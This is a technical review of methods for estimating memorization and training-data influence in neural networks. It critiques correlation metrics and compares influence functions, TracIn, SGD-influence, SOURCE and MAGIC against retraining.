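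A correlation of 0.79 is high, but predictions for individual examples can still be far off. The best straight-line prediction of memorization from CSL would account for 62% of the variance (0.79²) on CIFAR-100 and 41% on ImageNet. Its typical error would be 61% of the memorization scores' standard deviation on CIFAR-100 and 77% on ImageNet. This scatter isn't visible in Ravikumar and colleagues' binned plots, which show nearly straight lines.

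Final loss is nearly useless on CIFAR-100 but has a correlation of 0.50 on ImageNet, higher than curvature, loss sensitivity or forgetting frequency and about the same as CSG. The two datasets probably differ because networks fit CIFAR-100 almost perfectly, leaving final losses close to zero, while ImageNet is large enough that many examples still have substantial losses at the end of training. Anyone proposing a more elaborate score for ImageNet should therefore compare it with final loss, which takes only one pass over the data to compute.

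Incomplete fitting may also explain why CSL does worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, which has few images that the network never learns. Such an image has a very large CSL but a memorization score near zero, because the network gets it wrong whether or not the image is in the training set.

The correlations of 0.9 for label probability, 0.78 for EL2N and 0.79 for CSL aren't directly comparable. Label probability's is a rank correlation with the C-score on CIFAR-10, EL2N's is a rank correlation with the memorization score, and CSL's is a Pearson correlation with the memorization score on CIFAR-100. Pearson correlation may also understate how well CSL orders the images. Memorization scores can't exceed 1 while CSL has no upper limit, so the relationship is bound to curve at the top even if the order is right.

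### Cosine similarity and positive scores

The same results look much better when measured by cosine similarity instead of Pearson correlation. Among the 5,000 most memorized CIFAR-100 images, forgetting frequency has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the memorization score but a Pearson correlation of only 0.29. For curvature on the top 50,000 ImageNet images, the figures are 0.84 and 0.05.

The gap arises because neither kind of score is ever negative. For two lists with Pearson correlation r,

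cosine similarity = (1 + r v₁v₂) / √[(1 + v₁²)(1 + v₂²)],

where v₁ and v₂ are the standard deviations of the two lists divided by their means. If the scores are unrelated, r is 0 and the numerator is 1. The cosine similarity is then still close to 1 as long as neither list varies much relative to its mean.

The most memorized images all have high memorization scores, so v₁ is close to 0 and the formula reduces to about 1/√(1 + v₂²). Any score whose standard deviation is about 29% of its mean would then have a cosine similarity of 0.96 with memorization, even if it ordered the images randomly. Within the top group, cosine similarity therefore mostly reflects how little the training-dynamics score varies relative to its mean. Final loss has a cosine similarity of only 0.33 because a few images have large final losses and most have almost none. Loss sensitivity has a higher cosine similarity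 than CSL (0.97 versus 0.93), but the two have almost the same Pearson correlation, so this isn't evidence that loss sensitivity orders the images better.

Adding a constant to every score also changes the cosine similarity. The lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Adding 10 to every number raises it to 0.99, although the lists are still in opposite order.

The problem is smaller over a whole dataset, because memorization scores vary more, but it remains. On ImageNet, forgetting frequency has a cosine similarity of 0.49 but a Pearson correlation of 0.04, so an unrelated score would get roughly the same cosine similarity. This affects how to read the curvature results from Garg and colleagues, who used cosine similarity. In Ravikumar and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100, curvature had a cosine similarity of 0.69 but a Pearson correlation of only 0.49.

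Ravikumar and colleagues also give cosine similarities for CSL from three architectures on CIFAR-100:

| Architecture | All images | Top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Inception | 0.70 | 0.97 |

VGG16's score rounds to a perfect 1.00 on the 5,000 most memorized images and is the lowest on the full set. By the formula above, the 1.00 implies that VGG16's CSL values for those 5,000 images differed little relative to their mean, not that VGG16 ordered the images correctly.

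The Inception row also differs from the main comparison, which gives 0.87 for all images and 0.93 for the top 5,000. The 0.17 difference over all images is larger than CSL's lead over loss sensitivity or forgetting frequency in the main comparison. It could come from different training settings or from scaling the scores differently. Either way, a gap of 0.05 or 0.1 in cosine similarity between two scores is weak evidence that one is better.

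### The most memorized examples

CSL's Pearson correlation is lower among the most memorized images, falling from 0.79 to 0.40 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.64 to 0.21 on ImageNet. Some fall is inevitable when only images at one end of the scale are kept, because the real differences between them shrink and the errors don't. The fall alone therefore doesn't show that CSL fails on the images that matter most.

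Suppose that a cheap score equals the memorization score plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.27, and that memorization scores have a standard deviation of 0.35 over the whole dataset. The correlation is

0.35/√(0.35² + 0.27²) = 0.79.

Among highly memorized images alone, memorization scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.05/√(0.05² + 0.27²) = 0.18. The training-dynamics score is as accurate for these images as for the rest, but its correlation with memorization has fallen by more than three quarters.

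How far the correlation should fall depends on how tightly the top scores cluster. If both scores had bell-shaped distributions, keeping only the top tenth would reduce a correlation of 0.79 to about 0.47. Keeping only the top 50,000 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, or 3.9%, would reduce 0.64 to about 0.29. The observed values of 0.40 and 0.21 are a little lower. But real memorization scores cannot exceed 1 and many are close to it, so the correlation would probably fall further than in the bell-shaped case. Range restriction could therefore explain most or possibly all of the drop.

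Noise in the memorization scores explains little of their disagreement with the training-dynamics scores. On CIFAR-100, about 1,200 of Feldman and Zhang's 4,000 models were trained without a given image. If those models predict the image's label 10% of the time, the standard error of that estimate is under 0.01.

Whatever the cause, CSL is bad at ordering the most memorized images. For most purposes, it matters more whether CSL can find those images in the first place, and a correlation within the top group doesn't measure this. The comparison includes only the 5,000 images with the highest memorization scores, so it leaves out every image that CSL wrongly ranks near the top. It would probably omit the "crab" and "spider" pair, since each copy has a very high CSL but a memorization score of perhaps 0.5. It would probably also omit ImageNet images that the network never learns.

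A better test is recall at k. Take the k examples with the highest cheap scores, and count what fraction of the k most memorized examples they include:

recall at k = (number of examples in both top-k lists)/k.

If the scores had bell-shaped distributions with the correlations in the table, CSL's recall would be about 0.55 for the top 5,000 images of CIFAR-100 and 0.31 for the top 50,000 of ImageNet. Random guessing would give 0.10 and 0.04. On those assumptions, someone who used CSL to pick out the 5,000 most memorized CIFAR-100 images would miss about 2,250 of them and include the same number of others. The true recall could be higher or lower, but anyone with both sets of scores could calculate it quickly.

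When many memorization scores are close to 1, the cutoff at rank 5,000 is somewhat arbitrary, and a training-dynamics score can lose recall by swapping two almost equally memorized images across it. It would also be useful to fix a memorization threshold, such as 0.5, and plot recall against precision (the fraction of selected images above the threshold) as the selection grows.

### Changes with model size

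We can't tell from a correlation on one network whether a training-dynamics score changes correctly when the network changes. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (2023), Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues estimated memorization scores for a range of architectures, including seven ResNets with 8 to 110 layers on CIFAR-100. For each architecture, they trained 400 models on random 70% subsets. By Feldman and Zhang's bound, the typical error is at most about 0.11 with 400 models and 0.035 with 4,000, so Lukasik and colleagues gave up some precision to cover more architectures.

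Average memorization on CIFAR-100 rose with depth up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. Up to 20 layers, accuracy on images in the training subset rose faster than accuracy on images left out. Accuracy on the training subset then reached 100% while accuracy on the left-out images kept improving, so the difference between them shrank. On ImageNet, Lukasik and colleagues used MobileNets, small networks that never fit all the training data, and average memorization rose with size throughout.

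The averages don't show how differently individual images changed. Memorization of most CIFAR-100 images fell as the networks got larger, but for some it rose and then fell, and for others it kept rising even after the networks were large enough to fit all the training data. It was particularly likely to keep rising for ambiguous and mislabelled images. As a result, the distribution of scores developed two increasingly distinct peaks, one near 0 and one near 1. Estimation error can't easily explain these peaks, since random error would blur them together.

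Lukasik and colleagues then tested several measures that take less compute and had correlated strongly with memorization in earlier work. These measures did not reproduce the main trends.

A made-up example suggests why. Suppose a small network predicts a mislabelled image's given label 70% of the time when trained on the image and 20% when not, while a large network does so 100% and 5% of the time. The image's memorization score is then 0.50 for the small network and 0.95 for the large one. But the large network has enough capacity to fit the image by epoch 40, while the small one takes until epoch 120, so the image's CSL falls as its memorization score rises. A larger network tends to learn everything sooner, which lowers its training losses for memorized and unmemorized images alike. It is also less likely here to predict the image's label from the other images, but measuring that requires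 training models without the image.

This failure can occur even when rank correlations are high. If every image's CSL is halved in the larger network, the images keep the same order and the rank correlation with memorization doesn't change, but comparing average CSL would suggest that the larger network memorizes half as much. CSL can be useful for ranking images within one training run and still be misleading about which of two models memorizes more.

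A score could also have a perfect Spearman correlation with memorization but a distribution with a single peak instead of the two peaks. This wouldn't matter to someone who wants the 100 most memorized images, but it would to someone who wants to know how many images a network has memorized, since two separate peaks provide a natural cut-off.

Ravikumar and colleagues respond that CSL does capture the two peaks, but the histograms they cite show learning times on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, not CSL. They describe their separate CSL histograms as capturing a long tail, which is a different shape. Their evidence therefore supports a claim about learning time, which they define as the time when the running average of an image's squared input gradient falls below a threshold.

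That definition may also create some of the separation. An image whose first gradient is below the threshold counts as learned immediately, even if its gradient grows later. An image that starts above the threshold counts as learned only after enough small gradients bring the average down, which can take many epochs. Few images would then have learning times in between, whether or not the distribution of their memorization scores had two peaks. The histograms also don't show the effect of model size, which was the main subject of Lukasik and colleagues' work.

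Lukasik and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a small network to imitate the outputs of a larger one, reduces memorization mostly for images whose memorization rises with model size. A training-dynamics score that misses this rise may well miss the effect of distillation too.

### Shared reference scores

Almost all of this evidence comes from image classification, and much of it uses the same few sets of reference scores. Garg and colleagues, and Ravikumar and colleagues in both of their papers, compare their scores with the memorization scores that Feldman and Zhang released for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This makes the comparisons easy to repeat, but the papers' results are less independent than they seem. If training on 70% of the data distorts the memorization scores of images with few look-alikes, all of these comparisons are affected.

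Reference scores also depend on the architecture used to compute them. When Ravikumar and colleagues compare CSL from VGG16 with memorization scores from Inception, some of the disagreement may come from real differences in what the two networks memorize. Jiang and colleagues report correlations above 0.91, which suggests the problem is modest for common convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but they note that networks built on attention, the mechanism used in language models, might differ more.

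*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) checked the reference scores, Feldman and Zhang's estimates, against actual retraining. For each of 150 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images, it trained one network without that image and compared the result with one network trained on all the images. The estimates closely tracked these leave-one-out results, and the training iteration from which the network always classifies an image correctly closely tracked the estimates. This supports both the estimates and the iteration score, though the sample is small and the results are very noisy.

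When one network is retrained per removed image, chance has a large effect on the results. If each run yields only a right or wrong prediction, and true memorization scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even a perfect score would have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.58 with the results. This limit rises as the true scores cluster closer to 0 and 1. Noise between runs also affects the training-dynamics scores.

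Ravikumar and colleagues also measured the smallest change to a CIFAR-100 image that flips the network's prediction. They found that it tends to be smaller for images with high CSL and for images with high memorization scores. This is weak evidence that the two scores agree, because two scores can each have a correlation of 0.7 with a third quantity and still be uncorrelated with each other.

Outside classification, researchers have to decide what a training-dynamics score should match. A diffusion model doesn't predict labels that could be right or wrong, so Sule and colleagues define memorization as how much less likely the model would be to generate a training image if it had trained without that image. Computing this for every image would again require retraining. In their experiments, they instead counted how often models copied training images, and curvature on the training data tracked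 this count for the most-copied images. This result is about the model as a whole, so it doesn't establish that curvature ranks individual images correctly.

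## Errors in single-checkpoint influence functions

When a training-dynamics score disagrees with an influence function, the influence function may be wrong. It uses the gradients and curvature at a single checkpoint, and its estimates for neural networks often differ greatly from the results of leave-one-out retraining. Comparing the score with an influence function is still appealing because few people can train thousands of models to check the score.

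### Five differences from retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between the two into five parts:

| Part | Cause |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | The formula starts from the trained parameters, while retraining starts from scratch and may reach a different minimum |
| Proximity gap | Damping, the constant added to the Hessian's diagonal, acts as a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters |
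| Non-convergence gap | If training stopped early, retraining to convergence also includes the effect of training for longer |
| Linearization error | The formula extends a tiny change in an example's weight along a straight line until the example is gone |
| Solver error | Software only approximates the inverse Hessian |

The earlier data of nine zeros and a 10 illustrate two of these gaps. Suppose training stops at θ = 0.8, short of the mean of 1. Continuing without the 10 moves θ to 0, a change of −0.8. But continuing with the 10 would have moved θ to 1, so the effect of removal is −1. The influence function gives −9.2/10 = −0.92, which is closer to that effect than −0.8 is. With damping of 1, its estimate halves to −0.46.

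The warm-start gap arises because a network's loss isn't convex and can have many minima.

Bae and colleagues trained models on tasks ranging from regression to language modelling, then removed 20 random examples one at a time. They measured each of the five parts of the error by how much it changed the outputs on the training set. All five were small for regularized logistic regression, which has a convex loss. For neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps dominated, and the linearization and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller. In a small language model trained for only ten epochs, non-convergence contributed most. Stronger damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but increased the proximity gap.

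### The proximal Bregman response

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a different question. They call the answer to that question the proximal Bregman response. It consists of the parameters θ that minimize

(1/n) Σ_i D_i(θ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖²,

where θ_s is the trained model's parameters, z is the example to remove and λ is the damping. D_i, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the prediction on example i has moved from the trained model's prediction. For the squared error ½(f − y)², it is ½(f − f_s)², where f_s is the trained model's prediction, so the label y drops out. The trained model's own predictions replace the labels, which means that θ_s is the best solution until z's weight changes, even if training stopped early.

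The influence function therefore estimates how the trained model would change if it had to do worse on z while staying close to its current predictions and parameters. In the toy case, the change is −1.02 without damping, close to the influence function's estimate of −0.92. With damping of 1, the change is −0.48 and the estimate is −0.46.

On MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared the influence function's predicted changes in test loss with three references. The Spearman correlations were:

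| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Correlations between two unrelated lists of 20 removals would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the first column is consistent with no relationship. Removing one random MNIST image has very little effect, so chance differences between runs also lower these figures. The influence function may therefore be less wrong about the average leave-one-out effect than the table suggests.

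On LeNet, the influence function's estimates have a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with the proximal Bregman response but a Spearman correlation of only 0.52. The influence function therefore doesn't always produce a reliable ranking, even against the reference that suits it best. It probably got a few large effects right and ordered the small ones poorly.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the proximal Bregman response as the target for language models. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) likewise compares influence functions to fine-tuning near the final parameters rather than to retraining from scratch.

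### Self-influence of memorized examples

Linearization error can be small on average and still be large for memorized examples. Bae and colleagues averaged over outputs on the whole training set, so a large error on the removed example's own output would hardly affect their measure.

Kernel regression shows how large that error can be. The calculation here is an illustration, not a published result. Let r_i be the label of example i minus the trained model's prediction, and let A_ii be the amount by which that prediction rises when the label rises by 1. If training penalizes large weights, removing i lowers the prediction on i by

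A_ii r_i according to the influence function

A_ii r_i / (1 − A_ii) according to exact retraining.

The loss is convex, training has converged and the inverse Hessian is exact, so the whole difference is linearization error. It is largest when A_ii is close to 1, which means that the model follows the example's own label almost exactly. With a penalty of 0.01, two of the earlier examples give:

| Example with label 1 | Summed residual, no penalty | Influence function | Exact retraining |
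|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 1 | 0.0098 | 0.990 |
| One neighbour at similarity 0.9, with label 0.5 | 2.89 | 0.0254 | 0.528 |

The influence function is too low by a factor of 101 for the isolated example and 21 for the other, so it ranks them in the wrong order. The summed residual, the counterpart of CSL in this model, gives the same wrong order. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the influence function becomes proportional to the summed residual, so the two give the same ranking. A researcher who used the influence function as the reference would conclude that the summed residual was a perfect substitute.

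Something similar can happen in a classifier. If a network gives a mislabelled image's incorrect label a probability of 0.9999, the gradient on that image is tiny, and its estimated self-influence is usually tiny too. But a network trained without the image might give that label a probability of only 0.01, in which case the image's actual self-influence is large.

### Hard-sample bias and TAKE

*TAKE* (Vo, Nguyen and Gupta, 2026) describes a different problem, which it calls hard-sample bias, in dataset distillation. Distillation replaces a large training set with a very small one that trains almost as good a model. Self-influence at the final checkpoint is a poor guide to which examples matter for distillation. By then the model has already fitted the clean examples, so their gradients are close to zero and noisy examples get the highest scores.

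Their proposition assumes that every clean example has a gradient of length at most ε, and every noisy one a gradient of length at least δ. Let h_max and h_min be the Hessian's largest and smallest curvatures, and let c = h_max/h_min, its condition number. Then

average noisy self-influence − average clean self-influence ≥ (δ² − cε²)/h_max.

This lower limit is positive when δ/ε > √c. The proof bounds gᵀH⁻¹g, the self-influence of an example with gradient g, between ‖g‖²/h_max and ‖g‖²/h_min, then compares the lowest possible score for a noisy example with the highest possible score for a clean one.

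If h_max = 10 and h_min = 0.001, then c is 10,000 and the gradient ratio must exceed 100. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 2, the ratio is 200. Noisy examples then score at least 4/10 = 0.4 and clean ones at most 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1, so the gap is at least 0.3. With δ = 0.5, the limits are 0.025 and 0.1, and the proposition does not guarantee a gap. Vo and colleagues call the condition mild, but it may be demanding because curvature in neural networks varies enormously between directions. For plain gradient norms, which ignore curvature, the ratio only has to exceed 1.

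The premise that clean gradients vanish by definition at a minimum does not hold in general, because only the average gradient has to vanish there. For example, if a constant is fitted to nine zeros and a 10 using half the squared error as the loss, the minimum is at 1, where the gradient is 1 on each zero and −9 on the 10. If a network trains long enough to fit the noisy examples too, their gradients also shrink. The proposition best describes a model that has fitted the clean examples but not yet the noisy ones.

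Mislabelled examples have high memorization scores, so high self-influence is correct for measuring memorization. It is a bias when someone wants representative training data.

TAKE's remedy is to use gradients from the whole of training. It trains a linear classifier on top of a fixed text encoder, records the gradient norm of each example at 20 checkpoints, and computes

κ = Σ_t k(t)/I_t,

where I_t is the example's share of the total gradient norm at checkpoint t, and k(t) is a weight that decreases over time. Taking the reciprocal gives high scores to examples with small gradients, so κ ranks examples in roughly the opposite order to GraNd.

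The four made-up examples from earlier show the effect. If gradient norms are proportional to 1 − p and all checkpoints have equal weight, the last checkpoint alone gives the mislabelled example a score of 3.8, twice the unstable example's 1.9. Summing over all six checkpoints gives 15.5 for the mislabelled example, 23.8 for the unstable one, 35.3 for the rare one and 386 for the easy one. The mislabelled example then scores lowest, as intended, but the easy one gets most of the weight. This makes it hard to accept Vo and colleagues' suggestion that κ improves BERT, a pretrained language model, by favoring harder and more informative examples.

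To test the weights, Vo and colleagues reduced 120,000 news articles to 0.1% of their original size and trained BERT on the result. BERT's accuracy was 80.9% without κ, 78.3% with κ from the last checkpoint, 83.5% with equal weights over all checkpoints and 86.5% with exponentially decreasing weights. Scores from several checkpoints were clearly more useful than scores from one, but the experiment tests dataset distillation and includes no comparison with retraining, so it doesn't establish that κ or its reverse tracks leave-one-out effects.

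### Better inverse Hessians

How closely an influence function matches retraining depends heavily on how it is computed. Stopping the usual iterative method early has much the same effect as adding damping of about 1/(αJ), where α is the step size and J is the number of steps. For α = 0.01 and J = 1,000, the extra damping is 0.1, which is 100 times an intended damping of 0.001. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the multiplier is then about 10 instead of 1/(0.001 + 0.001) = 500. In a direction with curvature 10, the multiplier barely changes.

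Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) developed ASTRA to reduce this error in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC estimate and refines it, using EK-FAC again to speed up the process so that a few hundred iterations are enough. They tested it on small networks for tabular and image data, ResNet-9 with CIFAR-10, and a fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model. For each setting, they retrained the model on 100 random halves of the data and computed the LDS for 100 test examples.

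ASTRA's influence functions had an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging them over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. On ResNet-9, the averaged version reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Bae and colleagues had found that solver error was minor, but they used a different solver and compared single removals. Removing half the data produces much larger effects, and averaging over runs makes errors in the inverse Hessian easier to detect.

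Wang and colleagues also found that discarding low-curvature directions made the LDS much worse on two image datasets. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) instead saves storage by keeping detailed curvature only for the highest-curvature directions and assigning the damping value to all the others. On GPT-2, its LDS was close to the full matrix's, presumably because it keeps the gradients in the low-curvature directions and simplifies only their curvature.

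Even with an exact inverse, the LDS could fall below 1, because adding up scores leaves out effects that examples have only in combination. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) attributes the additivity of influence functions to their first-order approximation, which retraining doesn't make. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, adding up influence functions tends to underestimate the effect of removing a group of examples.

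### Sensitivity to settings

In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the settings of several attribution methods on MNIST, a two-class version of CIFAR and a text collection, and measured the LDS with 50 retrained models. Raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one version of the influence function. The LDS also depended on the checkpoint, and later checkpoints weren't always better. Epoch 5 was best for a small network on MNIST but poor for ResNet-9 on the CIFAR images.

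Stronger damping therefore improved agreement with retraining, even though Bae and colleagues showed that it makes the formula estimate something further from the effect of retraining. Damping probably helped because the inverse Hessian greatly amplifies the flattest directions. Without damping, any gradient error in a direction with curvature 0.000001 grows a millionfold. Wang, Deng and colleagues proved, under technical assumptions, that a Pearson version of the LDS usually rises as damping increases from zero. Too much damping eventually removes the curvature information.

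Choosing the damping by LDS would require the retraining that influence functions are meant to avoid. The paper instead proposes a number that needs only the trained model's gradients. Let g be the gradient of the output on a test example and F the average of each training gradient multiplied by its own transpose, which serves as an approximate Hessian. With

t_k = gᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏFg,

one picks the damping λ at which t₂/√(t₁t₃), averaged over test examples, is closest to 0.5. This gave a good and often nearly optimal LDS in six settings. The 0.5 is an empirical choice, although 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

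### A controlled test on language models

Sindlinger and colleagues instead tested whether the training sentences with the highest influence contain the relevant grammatical construction or fact. They removed every sentence they could find with that construction or fact, then trained one language model on the full text and another on the filtered text. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong. They used GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

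For each test case, they ranked about five million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself". The best results for the largest grammar model and the two fact models were:

| Property | Share of the top ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|
| "There" with words such as "few" | Up to 86% |
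| Word order in questions | Up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative context | Up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, general text collection | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, did best on all four grammatical constructions. Comparing gradients without curvature correction did worst overall. Keyword search found relevant sentences for reflexives 100% of the time and tied with the best influence function on question word order, but did worse on the rest.

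Sentences without the property can still be influential, so a low share isn't necessarily an error. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to predict "himself" after "the boy hurt". For facts, removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, so the models evidently relied on other evidence too. The experiment shows that influence functions often find relevant text, but it doesn't compare their scores with leave-one-out effects. Sindlinger and colleagues used one training run per model and mostly default settings, so their results may understate how well a well-tuned influence function can perform.

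### Choosing a reference for a cheap score

For memorization, the best reference is retraining on random subsets, because it estimates the memorization score directly. Usynin and colleagues point out that none of the low-compute difficulty and importance scores estimates self-influence directly, so their agreement with it has to be tested. Influence functions are a poor reference for this test because their estimates can be close to zero for examples the model has memorized completely.

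Retraining, averaged over enough runs, is also the best reference for how removing data would change another prediction. When that takes too much compute, an influence function with an accurate inverse Hessian and well-chosen damping is a reasonable substitute. For small adjustments to an existing model, the proximal Bregman response is a more relevant target than retraining, and a single retraining run from scratch could be more misleading than an influence function.

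Agreement between a training-dynamics score and an influence function is weak evidence that either matches retraining, because both often depend on the same gradients. For an example with gradient g, self-influence is gᵀH⁻¹g and the squared gradient norm is gᵀg. If gradient norms range from 0.01 to 1, their squares span a factor of 10,000, so the two scores may rank examples similarly even if both predict the effect of removal poorly. Damping, which replaces H with H + λI, can also create agreement. When λ is much larger than the curvature, self-influence is approximately gᵀg/λ, so raising the damping can make a gradient-norm score look more accurate when it is compared with influence functions.

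## Tracing one prediction to its training examples

One score per training example is enough to list memorized examples, but explaining a particular wrong prediction requires cross-influence, because the same training example can help one prediction and harm another.

Suppose a small classifier tells dogs from wolves by two features of a photograph: snow in the background and a dog's face. It gives "dog" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the sum of the weights of whichever features are present. Both weights start at zero, so every photograph starts with a probability of 0.5. A training step on an example with gradient g lowers the loss on a query (a prediction that someone wants to explain) by about η g·g_q, where g_q is the gradient of the query's loss. With a learning rate η of 0.1, one step on each photograph would have these effects:

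| Training photograph | Drop in its own loss | Drop in loss on another dog in snow | Drop in loss on another wolf in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in snow | 0.050 | 0.050 | −0.025 |
| Dog on grass | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Wolf in snow | 0.025 | −0.025 | 0.025 |

Training on the dog in snow raises the weight on snow, so the model becomes more likely to call a wolf in snow a dog. The three photographs rank in opposite orders for the two queries, so the better any single ranking fits one query, the worse it fits the other. The dog photograph's high self-influence suggests that it can affect other predictions, but doesn't show which ones or in which direction.

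*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) arranges the effects of training examples on queries in an influence matrix, with a row for each query and a column for each training example. Using one score per example means using the same row for every query. Removing an example and retraining fills in one column, but explaining a prediction requires a whole row, which several methods estimate from checkpoints.

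### TracIn and the steps it ignores

TracIn takes the least compute of these methods. It adds up gradient products over saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ_i η_i ∇L(z, θ_i)·∇L(q, θ_i).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that training on z lowers the loss on q if the product is positive and raises it if the product is negative. Setting q = z gives the self-influence score. For batches of b examples, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) also divides by b, which doesn't affect the ranking if b is constant.

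The checkpoint formula assumes that training uses each example once between checkpoints. Tracing every training step instead would give two identical examples different scores, because they appear in different batches. The checkpoint formula gives them the same score, so *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* describes it as closer to the average influence over random training orders.

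*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save compute, and warns that TracIn overrates outliers with very large gradients. If gradient lengths vary much more than gradient directions, the same few outliers will have the largest scores, positive or negative, for almost every query. TracIn, like a single score per example, then does little to identify which examples matter for a particular query.

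The effect of later steps, which TracIn leaves out, can also differ between queries. Suppose the classifier trains on the dog in snow first, and the next 50 steps all use wolves in snow. Training on the wolves lowers the weight on snow, and lowers it more if it starts higher, so only about 36% of the dog's effect on that weight remains. The dog's effect on the weight for the face doesn't change. Compared with a model that skipped the dog, the final model's loss is 0.055 lower on the other dog in snow and 0.003 higher on the other wolf. The gradient products from the dog's own step predict a decrease of 0.050 and an increase of 0.025, so they overstate the increase in the wolf's loss about eightfold.

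### SGD-influence and SOURCE

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, account for those later steps. Suppose leaving out an example shifts the parameters by Δ. The gradient of the next batch then changes by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian of the loss on that batch. The next update subtracts an extra ηHΔ, which leaves a shift of (I − ηH)Δ. Every later step multiplies the shift by another factor of this kind, so leaving z out of step t changes the final loss on q by about

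η_t ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1})] ∇L(z, θ_t),

where θ_T is the final model. A positive value means that the model does worse on q without z. This is SGD-influence. In the dog and wolf example it gives 0.055 and −0.003, matching the actual effects.

Unlike influence functions, SGD-influence doesn't require a convex loss or a model at a minimum, because it follows the steps that training took. It is still a first-order approximation, so it ignores any part of the effect that isn't proportional to the example's weight. It also requires the batch order and the parameters at every step, while TracIn needs only a few checkpoints.

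*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduced SOURCE, which avoids most of this storage. As Wang and colleagues describe it, SOURCE divides the run into segments and assumes the gradients and curvature within each segment are independent and don't drift. This lets it replace the K factors in a segment with a single power, (I − ηH)^K, where H is the segment's average curvature. A few checkpoints are enough to estimate H.

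In a direction with curvature h, an example's contributions over one segment add up to its average gradient times

(1 − (1 − ηh)^K)/h.

With η = 0.01 and K = 1,000, this multiplier is 0.1 when h is 10, the same as the 1/h of an influence function. When h is 0.001, the multiplier is 9.95, far below 1/h = 1,000 and close to TracIn's ηK = 10. SOURCE therefore acts like an influence function in directions of high curvature and like TracIn in directions of low curvature. It ignores changes in gradients and curvature within a segment, so it is probably least accurate early in training, when both change fastest.

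### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the first-order effect exactly. It gives each example a weight of 1 if it is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. Training is a sequence of differentiable updates, so the final loss on a query is a differentiable function of these weights. Backpropagating through the whole training run gives the derivative of this loss with respect to every weight at once. For plain SGD, each derivative is, apart from its sign, the sum of the example's SGD-influence terms over all the steps that used it. For other optimizers, the derivative also accounts for their internal state.

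The backward pass needs the state of training at every step, in reverse order. Storing every state would take too much space, so the software saves some and recomputes the rest. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) report in *MathaMAGICal* that, for a run of T steps, this takes about T + T log T training steps and log T saved states. With base-2 logarithms, a run of 30,000 steps would need about 15 saved states but 16 times the original number of steps. Saving more states reduces the recomputation, and Chen and colleagues describe the computation required as comparable to training.

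Each of these replays gives one row of the influence matrix, so explaining 1,000 predictions separately takes 1,000 replays. Chen and colleagues need fewer because a replay can also return a weighted sum of rows. For example, replaying the summed loss on the two queries above would give 0.025 for each dog and 0 for the wolf, with help and harm partly canceling. They measure a few well-chosen sums and estimate each row as the combination of those measurements closest to it. If the estimate captures 80% of a row's squared length, its predictions should correlate at about √0.8, or 0.89, with the exact row's. The estimates beat those of other methods using the same number of replays on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model.

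To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data and retrained. MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance.

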